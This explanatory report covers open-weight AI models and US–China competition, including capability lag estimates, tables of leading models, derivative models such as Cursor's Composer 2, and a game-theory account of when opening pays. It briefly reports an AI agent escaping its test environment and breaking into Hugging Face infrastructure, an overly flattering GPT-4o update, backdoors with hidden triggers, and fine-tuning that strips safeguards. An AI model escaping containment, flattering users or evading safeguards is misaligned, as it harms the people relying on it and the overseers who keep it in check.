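# Open-weight AI models and national competitiveness: backdoors, adversary access and whether a lead can last

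## What is an open-weight model, and why do countries want to lead in them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Examples are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on servers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Large open-weight language models became popular in 2023. By 2026 the United States and China were competing over them, and leaders in both countries had publicly supported them.

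### What a download gives its holder

A language model converts the user's words into numbers, combines them arithmetically with its own stored numbers, called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and the comparatively small amount of code that runs them has the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Copying a file that large still costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that developers spend on a leading model.

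The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by over 100 experts, ranks models by openness. The scale runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through those offered in chat apps and programming interfaces, to those with downloadable weights and finally those released with data and code as well. GPT-5, which OpenAI lets its customers fine-tune, falls just short of downloadable weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. Customers can therefore sometimes modify a closed model, but only on the developer's machines and under the developer's rules. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify it without the developer's involvement.

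The most obvious benefit of open-weight models is privacy. Hospitals and financial firms, for example, can run a model without sharing data with its developer, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 study of published weights. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. The company then completed the analysis by running an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on its own systems.

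No one can switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. In 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Customers who depended on them had no copies to run instead.

Not everyone who can download an open-weight model has the hardware to run it. Some models fit on a personal device, but K3 is a 1.56-terabyte file, too large for the memory of any ordinary computer, so most users will rent access to it from a company with a data centre. They have several providers to choose from. Willison found seven offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights were released.

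Anyone who holds the weights can also inspect them, running experiments on the model's internal workings that no closed service permits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Inspection is limited because the weights are a very long list of unlabelled numbers, with no record of how they got their values.

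Most of the economic activity around open-weight models comes from modifying them. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and downstream developers use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. They can also compress a model or merge several into one. A model made by changing or retraining someone else's released weights is called a derivative. American Action Forum counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than Meta's and Google's models have combined. Developers can easily build on models from other countries. For example, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

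People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which a downloader can leave off. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which further training can remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and fix the weakness.

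Finally, the holder can pass the model on, which makes release irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update to the closed GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which deters casual users, but existing copies continue to circulate. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

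### Open weights are not open source

Officials and journalists often call all these models "open source", as the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) did for K3. Willison observed that Moonshot's own materials consistently use "open weight" instead. Moonshot does so because its licence has conditions of a kind that are rare in open-source software licences. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

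The more important difference is what the developer withholds. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may describe data that it cannot share, but most open-weight releases still fail the training-data requirement.

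James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says that open weights let people run a model, but only open source lets them decide whether to trust it. People are increasingly using models that they can run but whose development they cannot retrace. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, the first year in which models that were only open-weight overtook truly open-source ones.

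### Three kinds of national lead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes two goals for America, to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and to have "leading open models founded on American values". A country can achieve either without the other, and "leading" could mean strongest or most popular. This section therefore uses a separate name for each of the three possibilities.

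- A country has the **frontier lead** if its developers have the strongest model of any kind, open or closed.
- It has the **release lead** if its developers have published the strongest open-weight model.
- It has the **adoption lead** if the most widely used open-weight models are its own.

In mid-2026 these leads belonged to different countries. The United States had the frontier lead. Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models generally trailed the best American closed ones, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimated that they lagged closed models by four months on average. China had the release lead. In August, Stanford HAI described K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet. China also had the adoption lead. Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 1.15 billion cumulative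 downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026 in *The ATOM Report*, against 723 million of American ones.

The lead in releases and the lead in adoption can also change hands at different times. On Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, but China did not overtake the United States in cumulative downloads until late July 2025. Lambert and Brand think that a slightly stronger model can gain far more users, because users of open models tend to choose the best available. But about three quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the strongest, so "best" must often mean the best that will run on the user's hardware.

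Adoption is also harder to measure than strength. Download counts can mislead, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while automated software may fetch another model thousands of times and never use it. Lambert and Brand therefore also look at derivatives and the volume of text that models process on OpenRouter, and find the same shift towards China. Researchers must also decide how to assign a model's nationality. Lambert and Brand use the headquarters of the organisation that releases it, which they concede is an imperfect proxy. For some of their counts, Longpre and colleagues instead credit a derivative to the maker of the original model, so Composer 2 is American under the first rule and Chinese under the second.

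Governments want the frontier lead because the strongest system can do things that others cannot, and the adoption lead because it brings influence. The White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, and that open models have "geostrategic value" because business and research worldwide might standardise on them. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) observes that for states worried about their sovereignty, a Chinese model they can download and control is an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider. Hedlin adds a diplomatic reason for the United States to have strong open-weight models of its own. If it proposed joint safety rules for such models without having any, Beijing might take the proposal as an attempt to hobble Chinese industry.

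### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta released the original LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. According to GZERO Media, the company's lawyers had warned that regulators might object to a model that criminals and foreign adversaries could exploit, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg went ahead. By early March, the weights had leaked online, according to a press report cited by NTIA. Meta released Llama 2 in July, in partnership with Microsoft.

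Chinese developers were among those who used Llama. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), they had suffered two shocks in late 2022, when the United States imposed export controls on advanced chips in October and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Many Chinese labs responded by building their first models on Llama and its design. Semafor notes that some policymakers criticized Meta over reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama to develop military applications.

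The American argument at this stage was mostly about what China might take. In July 2024 Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published essays on AI. Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, read them as a debate over how America should lead, in which Altman favoured more control and Zuckerberg favoured open collaboration. On China, Zuckerberg argued in a passage quoted by the technology writer M. G. Siegler that closing American models "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", because adversaries are good at espionage and a stolen model fits on a thumb drive. The government took a position closer to Zuckerberg's that same month, when NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions.

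After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, US officials had to consider American dependence on Chinese models as well as Chinese use of American ones. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks, and the news caused the chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. American start-ups began using R1, which made US officials uncomfortable.

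The Action Plan of July 2025 was partly a response. It let developers decide whether to release their models, but committed the federal government to a "supportive environment" for open ones. This included improving access to computing power for start-ups and academics and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. The plan also directed a Commerce Department centre to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The following month OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

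Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. For eleven days it was available only as a service, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. Within three days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand far exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that this shortage is one reason to publish the weights, because other companies' data centres can then serve the model. In Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI.

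GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, during a dispute over whether it had trained the model on the outputs of American models, which it denied, and whether Washington should restrict Chinese releases. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed restrictions and wrote, in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), that the goal should be for American open models "to be the best globally". Meta announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

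Governments that want such a lead face two problems. The first is that foreign models may contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a topic. A model's makers, or someone who tampered with its training data, could have planted one, and without that data a user cannot retrace how the model came to behave as it does. "We might not know what's in there," Landay told Scientific American. The second is that a country's rivals can download its open-weight models like anyone else, study them and build on them, as Chinese labs did with Llama and Cursor did with Kimi, so a lead in published models may not last.

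## How far ahead is anyone in released models, and for how long?

Analysts usually measure the gap between two groups of models in time, because few people know what a six-point difference on an AI test means. They take the best open-weight model on a given date, find the first closed model that did as well, and call the number of days between the two the lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a single estimate of general ability that the testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* derives from all its separate evaluations. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind,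 because the lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Estimates of two months and three months may therefore describe the same pair of models.

### Open models against closed ones

Epoch AI has estimated the average lag twice, both times with its own Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. In outline, the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and α_b values together from a large table of results and publishes C_m as the model's score.

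In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. There was no lag for part of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The second estimate, which covers January to May 2026, is four months. The first estimate's confidence interval is so wide that the rise from 3.5 months to four is not evidence of a trend.

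Four months is also a lenient figure. Because every score has a margin of error, Epoch AI looked each day for the latest closed leader that the best open model had plausibly caught, meaning that the open model beat it in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the frontier since September 2024.

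Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts treat an open model that scores just below a closed one. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was five months behind if matched with Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight if matched with GPT-5. Raschka uses the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, which gives the five-month figure. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both groups and measure the gap between the curves (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

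Data on task length give a similar result. The evaluation group METR measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. From METR's figures, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months. Task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Open models lag further in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in hacking skills. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, the kind most people download, take up to a year to match the frontier.

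Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is. They divide the history of language models into eras, each beginning with a closed model that had a new kind of ability, and measure how long open developers took to match that model. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of models that reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 matched it after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 began the era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, and Kimi K2.6 matched it after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

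The halving depends on which model marks the start of the era. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and open models took six months to pass it. Three eras are also very few to draw a trend from.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds a steeper fall, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. That calculation grades old models on tests hard enough for current ones, and such tests rank weaker models unreliably. Raschka's figures do not fall steadily: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, each measured on the day the weights came out.

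### Why private tests show a longer lag

The longest estimates come from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. The comparison sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model does. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison includes about 110 such intervals. In the latest data, from the first half of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, which contradicts the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

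Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, and sometimes its answers, so they may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. A developer who keeps them out can still build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. The model will then do better on that benchmark than on unfamiliar work of the same difficulty. Closed developers can do both too, so this explains the longer lag on private benchmarks only if open developers do it more, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible. The 17-benchmark comparison adds that the big closed laboratories have more business customers, whose varied work gives them something other than benchmarks to optimise for. It suggests that the lag on real work is even longer, but calls this speculation.

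The lag on private benchmarks may also be exaggerated. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. All the benchmarks the study classed as reasoning tests are private, so any effect of their secrecy is hard to separate from any effect of their subject. Eight to ten months is therefore probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

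Newer results show the same pattern. In December 2026 Amazon (2026) published test scores alongside Ergo, its first fully competitive open-weight model. On DeepSWE, a public set of programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). Amazon also tested the models on programming tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of training. On those, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Astra 80.8, against 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for K3.1 Pro. Amazon had little reason to flatter its closed rivals, so the size of that gap is credible. Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence, because Amazon was testing its own model on its own tasks.

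But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. Terminal-Bench Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, is public too, and Astra scored 67.9 on it against 35.7 for K3.1 Pro. The benchmark is still at version 0.1, so developers have had little time to prepare their models for it.

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that customers can already use. Developers finish training a model before they release it, and Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at 218 days for OpenAI's GPT-4 and up to 114 days for Anthropic's more recent Fable. The best model inside an American laboratory may therefore be several months further ahead of the best open one than these figures show.

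### China against the United States

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

That average is longer than Epoch's three or four months for open models because Chinese developers did not always make the best open models. When the 17-benchmark comparison was repeated with Chinese open models alone, the results were nearly the same back to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese lag was notably longer. Today China's strongest models are mostly open. In Epoch's scores to May 2026, the open Kimi K2.6 was slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so the Chinese lag and the open-model lag were almost equal.

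The percentage gap between two models' test scores is a poor guide to how far apart they are in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, and called this near parity. But K2.6 was only 4 per cent below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, and at the frontier's recent pace that gap represents nearly six months of progress.

Among open-weight models, the United States trails China. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* (a comparison of open-weight models) ranked Chinese models in the first four places: Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points, Tencent's Hy4 with 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 32. The best American model was Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 31. Beam, from the start-up Reflection, had 18, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had 14. Without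 K3.1 Pro, China's lead over the best American model would have been four points instead of 15.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, after that ranking. In Amazon's results, it scores below K3.1 Pro on eight of nine public benchmarks and above it on all three of Amazon's own. It is well ahead of Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open, which scored 56.6 on DeepSWE. Its lead over Inkling 2 Small is less secure. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported a four-point margin on Agent Arena, where Ergo came fourth among open models from all countries.

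Raschka puts the two countries' leading open models about three months apart. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. That put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The gap is much smaller when measured between open release dates. The American model Ergo appeared only 27 days after China's K3.1 Pro, a stronger open model, whereas closed developers had taken three months to advance from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3, the model with which Moonshot had startled Silicon Valley in July, implies that closed models had reached its level by 23 April, well before they reached Ergo's. Ergo was therefore stronger than K3.

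### How long first place lasts

The table below lists the strongest open-weight model at each date since July 2024, with the number of days before a stronger one replaced it. The order follows Epoch's scores up to Kimi K2.6, except for the original R1, which is placed by its reported parity with OpenAI's o1. From GLM-5.2 onwards, the order follows Artificial Analysis results compiled by yaroslavvb and Raschka. The release dates match the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The date for GLM-5.2 is worked out from its reported lag behind GPT-5.4.

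| Strongest open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 23 July 2024 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 26 December 2024 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 January 2025 | 128 |
| DeepSeek R1, May update | DeepSeek (China) | 28 May 2025 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July version | Alibaba (China) | 25 July 2025 | 129 |
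| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 1 December 2025 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 27 January 2026 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 7 April 2026 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 20 April 2026 | about 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | about 16 June 2026 | about 41 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 27 July 2026 | 100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 4 November 2026 | 29 by 3 December, still first |

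Eleven models have gained and lost first place, holding it for a median of 58 days and a mean of 76. yaroslavvb found 23 successive leaders among 324 open models up to June 2026, which is also roughly one every two months.

Several of the handovers are too close to call. DeepSeek V3.2 beat Qwen3 by less than a point on Epoch's index, where each score has a margin of error of several points. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B dated September 2024 scores slightly above Llama 3.1 in Epoch's data, so Meta may have led for fewer than 156 days. Kimi K3 may also have led for fewer than a hundred days, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and it led open models on at least Epoch's hacking tests.

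Changes to the tests can also reorder the models. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first at 54 points, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. yaroslavvb, using a later version of the same index, counts V4 Pro as a new leader, so it must have outscored K2.6 there. Different choices would shift many of the dates by weeks, but no plausible ranking would keep any of these models in first place for a year.

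A developer can stay in the lead longer than any one of its models by releasing a better one. DeepSeek led for 211 days with three models in a row, and Moonshot had led for 129 days by 3 December 2026 with K3 and K3.1 Pro. A country's lead can last even longer. By the same date, Chinese companies had had the strongest open-weight model for 707 days, since the release of DeepSeek V3. In that time first place changed hands ten times among models from four Chinese companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never led, because the July version of Qwen3, which Alibaba had released eleven days earlier, scored five points higher on Epoch's index.

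China's release lead has lasted because several of its companies kept overtaking one another. No single release kept China ahead for more than about four months. To keep such a lead, a country needs developers who between them can publish a new best model about every two months and are willing to give each one away.

Closed models also replace one another quickly. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which publishes the weights of its leading models, have between them released a model every 51 days on average since 2025. Part of the turnover in the table would therefore happen even if no developer could learn anything from a rival's weights, so the speed of the turnover does not prove that publishing weights is what makes a lead short.

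## Why does releasing a model shrink the lead it represents?

The case that publishing weights shortens a lead depends on what a release gives to rivals. Critics of open weights, as Just Security, an online law and policy journal, summarises their view, think that it simply hands American frontier technology to Chinese and other competitors for free. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it.
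2. Once the weights are public, every rival can have the same file on the same day.
3. Rivals can build on the file without repeating the training behind it.
4. The developer cannot take it back.

If all four hold, a lead that consisted of having the model ends on the day of release. Moonshot controlled who could run K3 until it released the weights on 27 July 2026. From then on, any laboratory with enough chips could run K3 as well as Moonshot could, and Moonshot could not see how they used it. NTIA made the same point about American models in 2024, noting that a foreign military can run and specialise downloaded weights on its own machines without the developer seeing.

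Step 3 matters most because a rival can draw level by copying a model, but it can overtake only if it can also improve what it copied.

### What Cursor did with Kimi

The best-documented case of such improvement is Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first compared several base models on how well they predicted its private code, their programming knowledge and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how much each would cost to run, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters.

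Cursor then trained the model in two stages. The first continued the next-word prediction that all language models start with, this time mostly on code. The second used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in copies of real Cursor sessions, and the training strengthened the behavior that scored best. Composer 2 was on sale by 20 March 2026, 52 days after Moonshot published K2.5.

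Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports scores of 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same test. Cursor drew the tasks from its own engineers' work, so the comparison probably favours Composer. Even so, Cursor had never led the field, and it came close to the best closed coding models within two months of downloading another developer's model.

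Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share of the computing power at 85 per cent. That extra training raised the score on a harder version of the benchmark from 52.2 to 63.2. The download therefore saved Cursor a minority of the computing bill. It also saved the months Moonshot had spent on the base model and the cost of any failed experiments, which those percentages don't include.

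The saving is larger for a firm that only wants to sell access to a model. Research and training can take more than half of a major laboratory's computing costs, according to the magazine Palladium, and a firm that hosts someone else's weights pays none of those costs.

Other American firms have also used Chinese models. Fireworks, which hosts models for other companies, retrained Kimi K3 to reason more briefly and released its version 58 days after Moonshot published the weights. Two committee chairmen in Congress have sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's parent, Anysphere, about their use of Chinese models. The chairmen conceded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that such models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost and let companies avoid depending on a few closed suppliers.

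### Borrowed designs

A rival can also gain from a release without using the weights. Running a model requires knowing its architecture, which defines how the weights are used to compute an output, so publishing weights in usable form means publishing the architecture too. Other laboratories can then train their own models with the same architecture.

One example is attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text, or token, to the ones before it. Attention uses a great deal of memory and computing power on long texts. DeepSeek designed a version called multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of the earlier text. It later added DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out a limited number of earlier tokens and ignores the rest. Of the 101 models in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 24 use multi-head latent attention or a close relative,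 including models from Mistral in France and Sarvam in India.

The same is true of all six Moonshot and Z.ai models that have held first place among open-weight models since DeepSeek lost it. The latest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, borrows more from DeepSeek. Moonshot made it by converting 24 of K3's layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention and training the model further, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, from August, replaced most of the DeepSeek-style layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a Moonshot design.

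These mechanisms mainly make models cheaper to run, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek lost first place because of them. But this case shows that a rival can overtake a developer with a model that uses the developer's own published design.

### Having the best model and making the next one

A developer can lead by having a better model than anyone else or by being better at making the next one. Publishing weights gives away all of the first advantage but only part of the second. Rivals get a starting point and an architecture, but not the training data, the chips, the staff or the results of experiments that the developer never wrote up.

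Cursor's later work shows how much the second advantage depends on resources that a model download doesn't include. While selling Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times the computing power. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the July launch of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's first model since acquiring Cursor. Cursor says the model's training data included trillions of tokens on how programmers and AI agents work in Cursor's software. Moonshot has no access to that data, although its model helped Cursor compete for the customers who produced it.

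Chinese companies could keep the release lead even though none of their models stayed on top for long, because they gave rivals a model with each release but together kept their ability to produce another.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if laboratories gave away the second advantage too. In its model, laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and faster research raises a risk of catastrophe that they all share. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would extend this to 69 months. If every laboratory instead published each finding immediately, they would slow to that pace without any limit, partly because none could get ahead by hurrying.

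The durations come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the logic is still useful for identifying what a lasting lead requires. Gan points out that in practice releases come with a lag, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. The lag and the private research allow a laboratory that publishes its weights to get ahead again.

### When opening pays

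If a release shrinks the developer's lead, it may seem odd that anyone publishes. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, offer an explanation from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their players are companies or countries in a race for scientific progress. Each chooses whether to open its model (a = 1) or keep it closed (a = 0). Player *i* then ends up at the position

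μ_i = d_i + δ_i a_i + Σ Δ_ji a_j

Here d_i is the position the player reaches by its own work. δ_i is what it gains from opening, through outsiders' bug fixes and extensions, and through a reputation that helps it recruit. Δ_ji is what it gains if another player *j* opens, and the sum runs over all the other players. What each player wants to maximise is its distance from its best rival:

u_i = μ_i − max μ_j (over all *j* other than *i*)

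With a single rival, opening a model moves the player forward by δ_i and the rival by Δ_ij, so it is worthwhile only if the player's own gain is larger. Starting positions cancel out of this rule and matter only because they affect how much each side can learn from the other.

Suppose a leader is at 10 and a follower at 7. The leader's model contains much that the follower has not worked out, so opening it would give the leader 1 and the follower 2. The follower's model has less to teach. Opening it would give the follower 1 and the leader 0.3. The leader's margin in each case is:

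| | Follower stays closed | Follower opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stays closed** | 3 | 2.3 |
| **Leader opens** | 2 | 1.3 |

Staying closed adds a point to the leader's margin, and opening cuts the follower's deficit by 0.7 points, regardless of what the other side does. The leader therefore stays closed, the follower opens, and the margin settles at 2.3 points. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. It resembles the race in 2026, when the strongest American models were closed and the strongest Chinese ones were mostly open. If both sides opened, combined progress would rise from 18.3 to 21.3 points, but the leader's margin would shrink by a point.

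Now suppose the follower overtakes, so that it stands at 12 and the old leader at 11. The old leader now has more to learn from the follower's model than the follower has to learn from its own. If releasing the model still gives the follower 1 point but now gives the old leader 2, both end up at 13, so the follower keeps its model closed to protect its lead. It might stop releasing models even before it overtakes. If the old leader's gain rose in a straight line from 0.3, when the follower was three points behind, to 2, when the follower was one point ahead, it would exceed the follower's gain of 1 while the follower was still about 1.4 points behind.

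On this reasoning, we should not expect a country that publishes its best models because it is behind to keep doing so once it is ahead, or even close. There is little evidence so far to test this. Moonshot was still behind the best closed models when it published K3.1 Pro, so the theory does not clearly predict that it should have stopped publishing by then. Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B is harder to explain, because the model was level with the best closed model when it came out. The theory fits this case only if Meta expected to gain more from the release than its closest rival would.

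### Several rivals at once

With three or more players, positions affect the decision directly, because only the best rival counts. If a third laboratory starts at 6 in the original example and the follower's release raises it by 2, it ties the follower at 8. The follower has lost its whole lead over a direct competitor, but it still chooses to release, because its deficit against the leader has fallen to 2.3 and that is all it cares about in this model.

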